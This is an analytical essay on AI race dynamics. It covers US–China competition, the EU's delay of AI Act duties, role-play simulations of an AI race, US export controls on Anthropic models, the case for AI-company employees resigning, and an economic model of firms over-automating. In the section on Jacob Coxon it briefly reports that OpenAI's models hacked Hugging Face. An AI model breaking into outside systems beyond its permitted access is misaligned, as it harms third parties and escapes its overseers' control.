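For AI, the evidence of such an effect is still mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant there said its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same prediction as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped write the research behind Transformer's article, so the article does not independently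 support his earlier warning.

### Whether China is racing to build general AI

The China argument assumes that China is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Much of what Beijing has published suggests that its priority is to spread AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, covers science, industry, government services and daily life. According to Transformer, the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which are valuable mainly because so many people use them.

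China's Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording is cautious, and the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it suggests a machine that rivals people less strongly than the English term does. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which it would probably need to do for a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model.

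Chinese companies have bigger ambitions than these documents suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Chinese companies have less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap is also wide among larger companies. Alibaba pledged in 2025 to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon planned to spend four times as much in 2026 alone.

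National totals make the two countries look closer. Chatham House, a British research institute, puts China's expected AI investment in 2025 at $98 billion and private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion. The American figure excludes public money, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Chatham House also disagrees about motives, describing AGI or superintelligence as the key goal of the competition between the two countries.

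Several facts support that reading. China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips, which American export controls helped to cause, more than a lack of interest. Chinese models are also close behind American ones. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. A country that stays this close could start racing at short notice, and outsiders might not learn of a secret programme until late.

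Yet the gap would also be small if China's strategy were to follow the leading developers and spread its AI widely. In the week to 6 September 2026, Chinese models processed about 49 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many companies' models. Their low prices and downloadable weights fit that strategy. Wide use can still bring military and economic power, so the US government may have good reason to compete with China even if China is not aiming for AGI.

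The public evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Washington usually makes: some Chinese companies are trying to build general AI, while the government's published plans give priority to using AI widely. That weakens the case that an American pause would hand China a decisive victory, as do the American accusations of distillation. If Chinese developers depend on American models as heavily as the agencies allege, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy, and they too would slow down once they had caught up.

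### Competing for investment with lighter rules

Governments also compete for investment. A country that relaxes its rules may attract a data centre or an AI company that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If every country does the same, the investment may end up distributed much as before, with weaker protection everywhere. Even countries that cannot hope to build the most capable models can be drawn into this competition, because they want jobs and access to the technology from the companies that own it.

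Chatham House reports that Britain's government came to office promising to regulate AI but has instead concentrated on securing American investment. France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Technology companies made the same argument, and their spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

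In 2026 the EU postponed an important part of the Act, its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. These duties include risk management and human oversight, and many were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

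Rivalry over investment is one plausible cause of the delay. Chatham House says that pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and a wish not to stifle growth led to Europe's wider turn from safety to competitiveness. The European Commission gave the more practical reason that the technical standards showing companies how to comply were late. That would justify a delay even if no other country were competing with Europe. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so lawmakers were not simply removing rules.

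The postponement probably did little to speed up development of the most capable models. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI and fall largely on companies that sell or use systems for those purposes. European rules also apply to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, so a developer can't escape them by moving to a country with lighter rules. This makes competition between countries over AI rules weaker than competition over taxes. Companies can still withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

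### The Intelligence Rising games

Researchers can't rerun the contest between Washington and Beijing to see what would change it, but they can have people act it out. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

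Each turn represents about two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe, and the odds depend on earlier safety research.

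In the games, companies almost always raced when research was public. The players running them urged governments to take safety seriously but often gave it low priority in their own work. Teams tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc. Quite a few games ended up in an extreme form of the security dilemma, in which the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying its AI, usually for fear of what the winner would do with the technology.

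In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Games went better when states coordinated or when players paused development before the most advanced stage, so the rules did allow restraint.

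The teams may behave this way partly because they know when the game will end. A team that cheats on the last turn faces no retaliation, and a team that waits may lose its chance to win. Real governments do not know when their contest will end, but they might act similarly if they believed AI would soon settle it for good.

The paper's evidence is also weak as a guide to real governments. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged its outcomes and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also built the game so that companies would race unless governments acted. Most players were from Europe or North America and already interested in AI. The finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as "the United States" therefore reflects how such players imagine Chinese leaders more than it reflects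 the leaders themselves. Still, people who knew about the dangers raced readily once they had a side to play for.

### When Washington stopped a company

Government teams in the games usually reacted late, but the real US government has shown it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company disabled access to both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case of the United States using export controls directly against AI models instead of chips or other hardware.

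On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to certain trusted American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. It began restoring access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government. Altman said he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

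The government cited national security but gave little detail. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that officials never explained the controls and that Anthropic still did not know the reason for them when the controls ended. The Indian Express reports that the order came amid concern that Chinese, Russian and other foreign military and intelligence agencies could misuse advanced models. If that was the motive, rivalry with China led the government to hold back an American developer in June, three months before Trump cited the same rivalry as a reason not to slow down.

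Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented even the approval of Fable 5 as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). The government was evidently willing to interrupt a leading company's business for security reasons, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the following quarter. But the export-control order restricted who could use two finished models. To slow the training of new ones, officials would need a different kind of order, one that covered every developer so that it didn't just help Anthropic's rivals.

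## Why employees of AI companies stay

The people who train new models could slow a developer without any government order, by refusing to do the work. More than 1,200 of them signed the July 2026 petition for a way to slow AI development, but few have publicly resigned over it. Those who fear the technology and keep building it often reason in four steps:

1. If I leave, the company will hire somebody else and the work will go on.
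2. My successor may care less about safety than I do.
3. While I stay, I have some influence over how the company does the work.
4. Leaving would therefore make things slightly worse, so I should stay.

This replaceability argument applies Anthropic's reason for joining the race to one person. The first step can't support the conclusion alone, because if my job will get done the same way without me, I do no good by staying either. The conclusion therefore depends on the second and third steps.

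### What one departure removes

Suppose the company fills a vacancy with probability *p*, and the successor is *q* times as productive as the person who left. The departure then removes an expected 1 − *pq* of the leaver's contribution. If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the loss is 19 per cent. An employee would then be wrong to think that leaving changes nothing, but would overstate the effect about fivefold by assuming that all of their work would be lost.

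The answer changes with the supply of people who can do the job, as these invented figures show.

| Circumstances | Chance of replacement | Successor's relative productivity | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaver, many good applicants | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% |
| One leaver with rare skills | 0.5 | 0.7 | 65% |
| 200 leavers at once (average) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 72% |

When 200 people leave together, the best applicants fill the first vacancies, and weaker applicants or nobody fill the rest. The company loses the work of 144 researchers, compared with 38 if each leaver were as easy to replace as someone who left alone. Employees are therefore in something close to an assurance game, in which each sees little point in leaving unless they expect many colleagues to leave too.

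When an employee leaves, the company's loss can also differ from the industry's. If the company hires a replacement from a rival, the rival has to hire too, and the overall loss depends on who is eventually hired from outside the industry. If the employee joins a rival, the industry may lose nothing. Former employees can speed up the race by founding another competitor, as those who left OpenAI to start Anthropic may have done.

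A resignation that shifts public opinion can slow AI development far more than the loss of the employee's work does. Suppose the leading developers employ 5,000 researchers, and a new law would cut those researchers' output by a fifth for as long as the employee would have stayed. If the resignation raises the chance of that law by 0.1 percentage points, it removes the work of one researcher on average, five times the direct effect of leaving. Most resignations attract no attention and have no such effect.

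The second and third steps need a separate calculation. Suppose a researcher adds 10 units of danger by speeding up the work and removes 6 by making it safer, for a net of 4. A successor would add 9 and remove only 2, for a net of 7, and the company has a 90% chance of finding one. Leaving then results in 6.3 units on average, so staying is better even though the job does harm. But if the researcher removes only 3 units, staying results in 7, and leaving is better. The researcher breaks even by removing 3.7 units, nearly twice what the successor would remove. An employee who stays for this reason therefore needs to be much more useful to safety than their likely successor, and should be able to name decisions that went differently because of them.

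Two reasons for staying, that the company could easily replace the employee and that the employee can influence it from inside, are in some tension. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies listen to objections partly because they fear losing staff and struggling to hire more. An employee who is easy to replace therefore has less leverage, while one who is hard to replace would do the company more damage by leaving. The argument for staying is strongest for people whose technical skills are common but whose judgement on safety carries unusual weight with colleagues.

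### The chemist and the bandits

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the same excuse, using the example of a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will otherwise do it. Glover judged acts by their total consequences, so he accepted that an act that truly makes no difference to the outcome isn't wrong. But he thought people are too quick to conclude that their acts make no difference.

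One mistake is to treat a very small harm as zero. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who descend on a village and each steal a different villager's lunch. The next week, feeling some guilt, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

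AI development spreads responsibility in a similar way. If 2,000 researchers together bring a dangerous system forward by two years, each one's equal share is less than nine hours, which nobody would notice.

The principle does not refute the replaceability argument, though. If another bandit were waiting to replace any who dropped out, the villagers would lose just as many beans. With the 19 per cent figure, one researcher's departure delays the system by about 1.7 hours rather than nine. That is still a delay, but a researcher might have a larger effect in either direction by other means.

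Glover therefore looked for an answer in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere that another applicant might not have chosen. Refusing on principle can also change what colleagues think of the work, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, a small party that gains votes looks more likely to win and so attracts more votes. Glover conceded that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work might do better to take the job, though few AI researchers have so few alternatives.

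Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, was unconvinced by the reply "What if everyone accepted such work?" The full description of the act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone in that position did so, the result would be no worse. This reasoning is sound as long as the description is true. It may be true of any single AI researcher, but it cannot be true of all of them at once, because the companies would run out of qualified replacements.

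Bernard Williams, another philosopher, objected to judging acts only by their outcomes, because a person's integrity also depends on what they themselves do. A researcher who agrees with him could accept every number above and still resign. Glover replied that protecting one's integrity in this way may harm other people. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that Glover considers failing to do one's part unfair only if it burdens others, but that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong regardless. That criticism could apply to an employee who hopes for a slowdown but leaves it to colleagues to resign.

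### Pay, shares and belief in the work

An employee may also stay for reasons unrelated to this argument, such as to avoid forfeiting shares that have not yet vested. At Anthropic, new employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

An employee of an AI company might have a $2 million equity grant that vests over four years, with nothing before the sixth month. An employee who resigned after four months would get none of it, but would keep $250,000 by waiting two more months. If the rest vests monthly, each further month brings about $42,000 on top of salary, so there is never an obvious time to leave. An approaching share offering makes waiting even more attractive.

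Others stay because they like the work and expect it to do good. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto divides AI companies' staff into people who would rather be doing anything else but think AI will kill everyone without them, and people who want nothing more than to build it. Only the first group needs the replaceability argument to justify staying. Colleagues also have an influence, because employees are reluctant to say things in public that might make them look alarmist at work.

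Data on departures are limited. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Between a fifth and a third of recruits left within two years. All three companies kept growing, which suggests they can replace people who leave one at a time. The estimates do not show how many left over safety concerns or how many went to another developer.

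### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. He resigned on 8 September, after four months there, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

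His posts, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, describe the replaceability argument applied to a whole company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. An employee could call for different conditions without resigning.

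Coxon expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, Mint reports.

The first post drew more than 125 million views. Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 per cent. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out, and staff urged their executives to pause. This resembles one of Glover's spirals, since each person who spoke out made it easier for the next to do so.

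Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call for pacing. The resignation may have hastened it, but earlier events had already made such a call more likely. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, staff had signed their petition, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. A resignation seven months earlier had much less effect. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Scripps News reported in *AI safety shake-up*. The same month, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A researcher who resigns to change public opinion therefore depends heavily on timing.

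Coxon later said he was not sure he had been right to leave. At an event at Stanford University, he said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but kept his OpenAI shares, which he agreed were "blood money". He also claimed that the companies talked about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If he is right, the threat of resignations has some influence on executives' statements, but less on their actions.

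### How much influence insiders have

David Robinson left OpenAI despite having the kind of position that an employee might stay for, and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 releases of its most advanced models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

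Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this makes regular failures inevitable, and that each failure gets worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning, and thought that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Days earlier, it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests. Both accounts can be true, because a safety team may be able to stop a bad model without being able to change how the company works.

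Staff also need to be able to object safely if they are to have influence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in a case made public on 1 October. The company accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following its procedures. They say they acted within their duties, and they told the board that their dismissal was terrifying for those who remained, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI denies firing people for raising concerns, and one of its research managers endorsed the three researchers' recommendation to keep models' reasoning readable. Whoever is right about the dismissals, colleagues who see them as punishment may say less. Hubinger, by contrast, voiced his fears in public while working at Anthropic.

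Some people leave to work on the same problem elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Benton wants companies to disclose near-misses and submit to independent checks. An evaluator can press several developers for this at once, but can see only what they agree to show.

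### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning techniques behind today's AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) acknowledged real reasons to stay, including better access to information and resources. But he argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

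Bengio also doubted that people in his readers' position could judge their own reasons well. For years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he called this motivated reasoning. The replaceability argument is especially vulnerable to this bias because accepting it lets employees keep their salary, shares and friends. This is a reason to ask someone without a stake to check the numbers, though the argument may still be right in a given case.

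Bengio offered his readers an alternative in LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, but the offer also strengthens his case, since leaving does more good if the person who leaves then does useful work that would otherwise go undone.

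The best case for staying is that some work can only be done well inside an AI company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and constitution, as Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. An outsider can criticize the constitution but cannot use it to train Claude. Hubinger says openly that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which makes his position harder to dismiss as complacency. If the company is going to build superintelligence regardless, somebody has to look for a plan, and a safety researcher who leaves reduces that effort.

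Bengio's objection still applies to safety work that mainly makes a product easier to sell. But safety work can also delay a product, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows, so the case for staying probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon has a weaker case than someone whose tests can block a release.

Employees who stay can still speak out. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, is directed at employees who would prefer a ban on building human-level AI to the present race. In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She similarly urged employees who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

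That leverage may not last. According to the staff petition quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Once a model can do a researcher's job, *p* and *q* both approach 1, and a resignation removes almost none of the company's research capacity. If an employee stays in order to object at the decisive moment, the company may no longer need them by then.

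## Businesses that adopt AI because competitors do

AI that can do a researcher's job at Anthropic can also do jobs at businesses that buy AI but don't develop it. A business that replaces staff with AI cuts its wage bill, but the people it lays off then spend less at other businesses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which every firm faces this choice. In the model, competing firms replace more workers than is good for their own profits, even when they all foresee the fall in sales.

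### The AI layoff trap

In the model, *N* identical firms sell to the same customers. People do all the work at first, and each firm then chooses a share *α* of its tasks to automate with AI. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms start with the tasks that are easiest to automate, and each further task costs more to integrate into the business. The variable *k* measures how quickly this integration cost rises.

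Workers spend a share *λ* of their income in this market. Those who lose their jobs recover a share *η* of their pay from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes

*l* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

of customer spending. All the firms charge the same price and sell the same amount, so they share this loss equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but bears only *l*/*N* of the lost spending. It goes on automating until the cost of integrating one more task uses up what is left of the saving, which happens at

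*α* = (*s* − *l*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose a common level to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *l*)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, so each automated task saves 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the market and recover 30 per cent of any lost pay, so *l* is 0.35. With ten firms, automating a task costs the firm itself only 0.035 in lost sales. If *k* = 1, each firm automates 66.5 per cent of its work, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them. Averaged over all its tasks, a firm's profit rises by about 0.012 per task instead of 0.061.

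The number of competitors makes a large difference in this example:

| Number of firms | Share of work automated | Profit gain per task | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 25% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 37% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 47% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 49% |

A monopolist limits automation because it bears the whole loss of sales. With 100 firms, workers lose about half their income while their employers gain almost nothing from automating. The firms can even end up worse off than if none had automated. In the ten-firm example, this happens if laid-off workers recover 20 per cent of their pay instead of 30.

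### Why foresight and promises do not help

The firms in the model know all of this in advance. But a firm that held back would still lose sales because of its competitors' layoffs, and it would also give up the savings from automating. Automating 66.5 per cent of the work is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is each firm's most profitable choice whatever its competitors do.

This also means that firms in the basic model are not automating in response to their competitors, since each would automate just as much if it expected the others not to automate at all. Their problem is more like overfishing than a race. Each boat takes too many fish because the other boats bear most of the loss.

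When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI produce more per task than a person does, a firm that automates more than its competitors takes customers from them. This motive is closer to the one executives describe. But when all the firms automate more, nobody's market share changes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. If AI produces 10 per cent more per task, and spending from outside the market's own workforce comes to 1 per task, each of the ten firms automates about 77 per cent of its work, and all of them earn less than if none had automated. Their customers do get more goods for their money, which the profit figures leave out.

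A voluntary pact would not hold in this model. If all ten firms agreed to stop automating at 35 per cent, one that secretly went to 66.5 per cent would raise its profit gain from 0.061 to 0.111 per task and lower each of the others' gains by only 0.011. A smaller pact would not hold either. Five firms acting together would automate 52.5 per cent and gain 0.021 each, while the five outsiders would gain 0.036 each. A member that left would raise its gain to 0.026.

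The model has only one round, but firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes punish one that cheats. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt such punishment would work here, because firms cannot easily see how much of a competitor's work is automated, they often have many competitors, and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI is unlikely to reverse course.

A tax on each automated task works by reducing what the firm gains from automating. The right rate is the part of the loss that falls on other firms, *l*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 in the example. The saving per automated task drops from 0.7 to 0.385, and each firm chooses to stop after automating 35 per cent of its tasks. Averaged over all its tasks, however, the firm would owe about 0.110 in tax, more than its profit gain of 0.061. Firms would therefore have good reason to oppose the tax unless the government gave the money back. If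 each firm got back an equal sum regardless of how much it automated, it would keep the full 0.061. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, and if that helped laid-off workers recover more of their pay, the tax could fall over time.

In the model, a tax on profits would not change the most profitable level of automation, because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm does. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would support workers and raise sales, but it would not change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on automation would require the government to measure automation inside companies, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records, and it might drive work abroad if only one country imposed it.

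### How well the assumptions hold

The size of the trap depends heavily on how much income laid-off workers recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan as evidence that people who lose their jobs suffer large and lasting drops in income. The study found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms still earned about 25 per cent less several years later. That loss is serious, but these workers recovered about 75 per cent of their pay, compared with 30 per cent in the example.

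| Share of lost pay recovered | Share automated by each firm | Best share for all firms | Profit gain lost to the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% | 81% |
| 75% | 68.75% | 57.5% | 4% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

At the Pennsylvania rate of recovery, firms still automate too much, but it costs them very little. Workers might recover less from AI layoffs, because many people would be looking for work at once and AI might do some of the new jobs too. They might also recover more, since past economies eventually created new work for most people whose jobs disappeared. David George of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and has an interest in this view, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", as Fortune reported in May 2026. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms in the model would automate too little instead of too much.

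The model has not yet been tested. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for is falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and acknowledge that this would take faster and larger job losses than have happened so far. American employers cited AI in about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025, or roughly 5 per cent. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

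The model also includes lost revenue as a loss but leaves out what buyers save. When spending falls, the firms sell the same quantity of goods at a lower price, which hurts them but lets anyone who still has an income buy the goods for less. In the example, what workers can afford therefore falls by less than their income does.

A deeper objection is that the money firms save on wages may still get spent. Much of it goes to the firms' owners, who save more of it than workers would and spend less on everyday goods. In a frictionless economy, the extra saving would push interest rates down until other people borrowed and spent the money. Total spending would hold up, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that there would then be no case for their tax. But they argue that spending does fall if interest rates are already near zero, or if laid-off workers cannot borrow to get through the transition.

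The first condition did not hold in the United States at the end of 2025, when the central bank's main interest rate was above 3.5 per cent and had plenty of room to fall. The second is more plausible, since few banks lend much to people without jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to American growth in early 2026, which they consider consistent with weakening demand from workers. It is equally consistent with their critics' view that investment replaces the lost spending.

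Finally, few people spend half their pay with their employer's direct competitors, so the ten firms make more sense as a stand-in for the thousands of businesses that sell to ordinary households. With that many firms, each bears almost none of the loss it causes, and a voluntary pact becomes even less likely. But the objections about new jobs and interest rates are also stronger for a whole economy than for a single market.

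### What executives report

Surveys of executives give some idea of how often fear of competitors leads companies to invest in AI. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). Most worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026). BCG asked, "Which of the following best reflects how you feel about investing in AI?" The table shows how many chief executives chose each of two answers.

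| Chief executives in | "Confident that AI will pay off" | "Pressured to act or risk falling behind" |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

Confidence was the more common answer everywhere, although about a quarter of British and American chief executives chose pressure. Respondents had to choose the answer that fitted best, so chief executives who felt both confident and pressured could report only one. The national samples are also small. If chief executives made up the same share of respondents in every country, the British figure of 26 per cent is based on about 54 people and could be off by 12 percentage points either way.

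The pressure may come from investors as well as competitors. BCG suggests that Western chief executives feel more pressure because stock-market investors there judge them on short-term results. Half of the chief executives in the survey said their job stability depended on getting AI right. A chief executive in that position may find it safer to adopt AI when competitors do, even if it does little for the company, much as a fund manager may find it safer to buy what other funds buy.

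Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65 per cent of 2,500 chief executives in 23 countries feared their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. The published statement does not mention competitors, and Cisco does not give the exact question, though people often cite such figures as evidence of a race. A chief executive could agree with the statement simply because AI had worked well. In the same survey, 60 per cent said that AI had beaten their expectations in 2025.

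In an earlier IBM survey, reported in 2025, 64 per cent of 2,000 chief executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. This is the clearest admission of competitive pressure of the three, but those technologies need not have included AI, and a company may buy a technology on a small scale to find out what it is worth.

Of the three survey sponsors, BCG and IBM advise companies on adopting AI, IBM also sells AI software, and Cisco sells the networking equipment that AI systems run on. All three benefit from reports that competitors are moving ahead or that AI pays off. This is more reason to distrust the overall level of enthusiasm in the surveys than the differences between countries, which are harder to explain as a sales pitch.

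### Whether a competitor's adoption changes a firm's plans

Executives may not know why they invest in AI, or may not want to say. Nor does adoption at the same time show that firms are responding to their competitors, because a better model or a fall in prices would lead all of them to adopt together. Researchers have therefore run experiments that change what a firm believes about its competitors and leave everything else the same.

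Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders?*, ran such an experiment within a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission in late 2025. Senior managers at 3,316 firms in 12 euro-area countries estimated how many similar firms had invested in AI in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the managers the true figures. All the managers then said what share of their firm's investment over the next 12 months would go to AI.

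On average, firms had underestimated the share of similar domestic firms investing in AI by 14 percentage points. Those that learned the actual share planned to put 10.1 per cent of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3 per cent among the others. Baumann and colleagues estimate that a firm raises the AI share of its planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each additional percentage point of domestic peers it expects to invest in AI. Beliefs about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect.

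This is good evidence that other firms' behaviour influences a firm's plans, but the firm may be learning from its competitors rather than fearing them. If a similar business nearby buys AI, the technology probably suits businesses of that kind. Under either explanation, we would expect domestic firms to have more influence than foreign ones.

Baumann and colleagues compared markets to try to separate the effect of fear from that of learning, since a firm with few competitors can still learn from others but has less reason to fear them. The effect was 0.80 in markets with many competing firms and 0.42 in markets that a few firms dominate. It was also larger for small firms than for large ones. These differences suggest that fear contributes, but they are imprecise, and learning could still explain much of the effect, since it was 0.42 even in the less competitive markets.

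Firms underestimate how many of their competitors use AI, and accurate information made them want to invest more. This also complicates the usual account that hype frightened managers into buying AI, because frightened managers would probably have overestimated how many competitors were using it.

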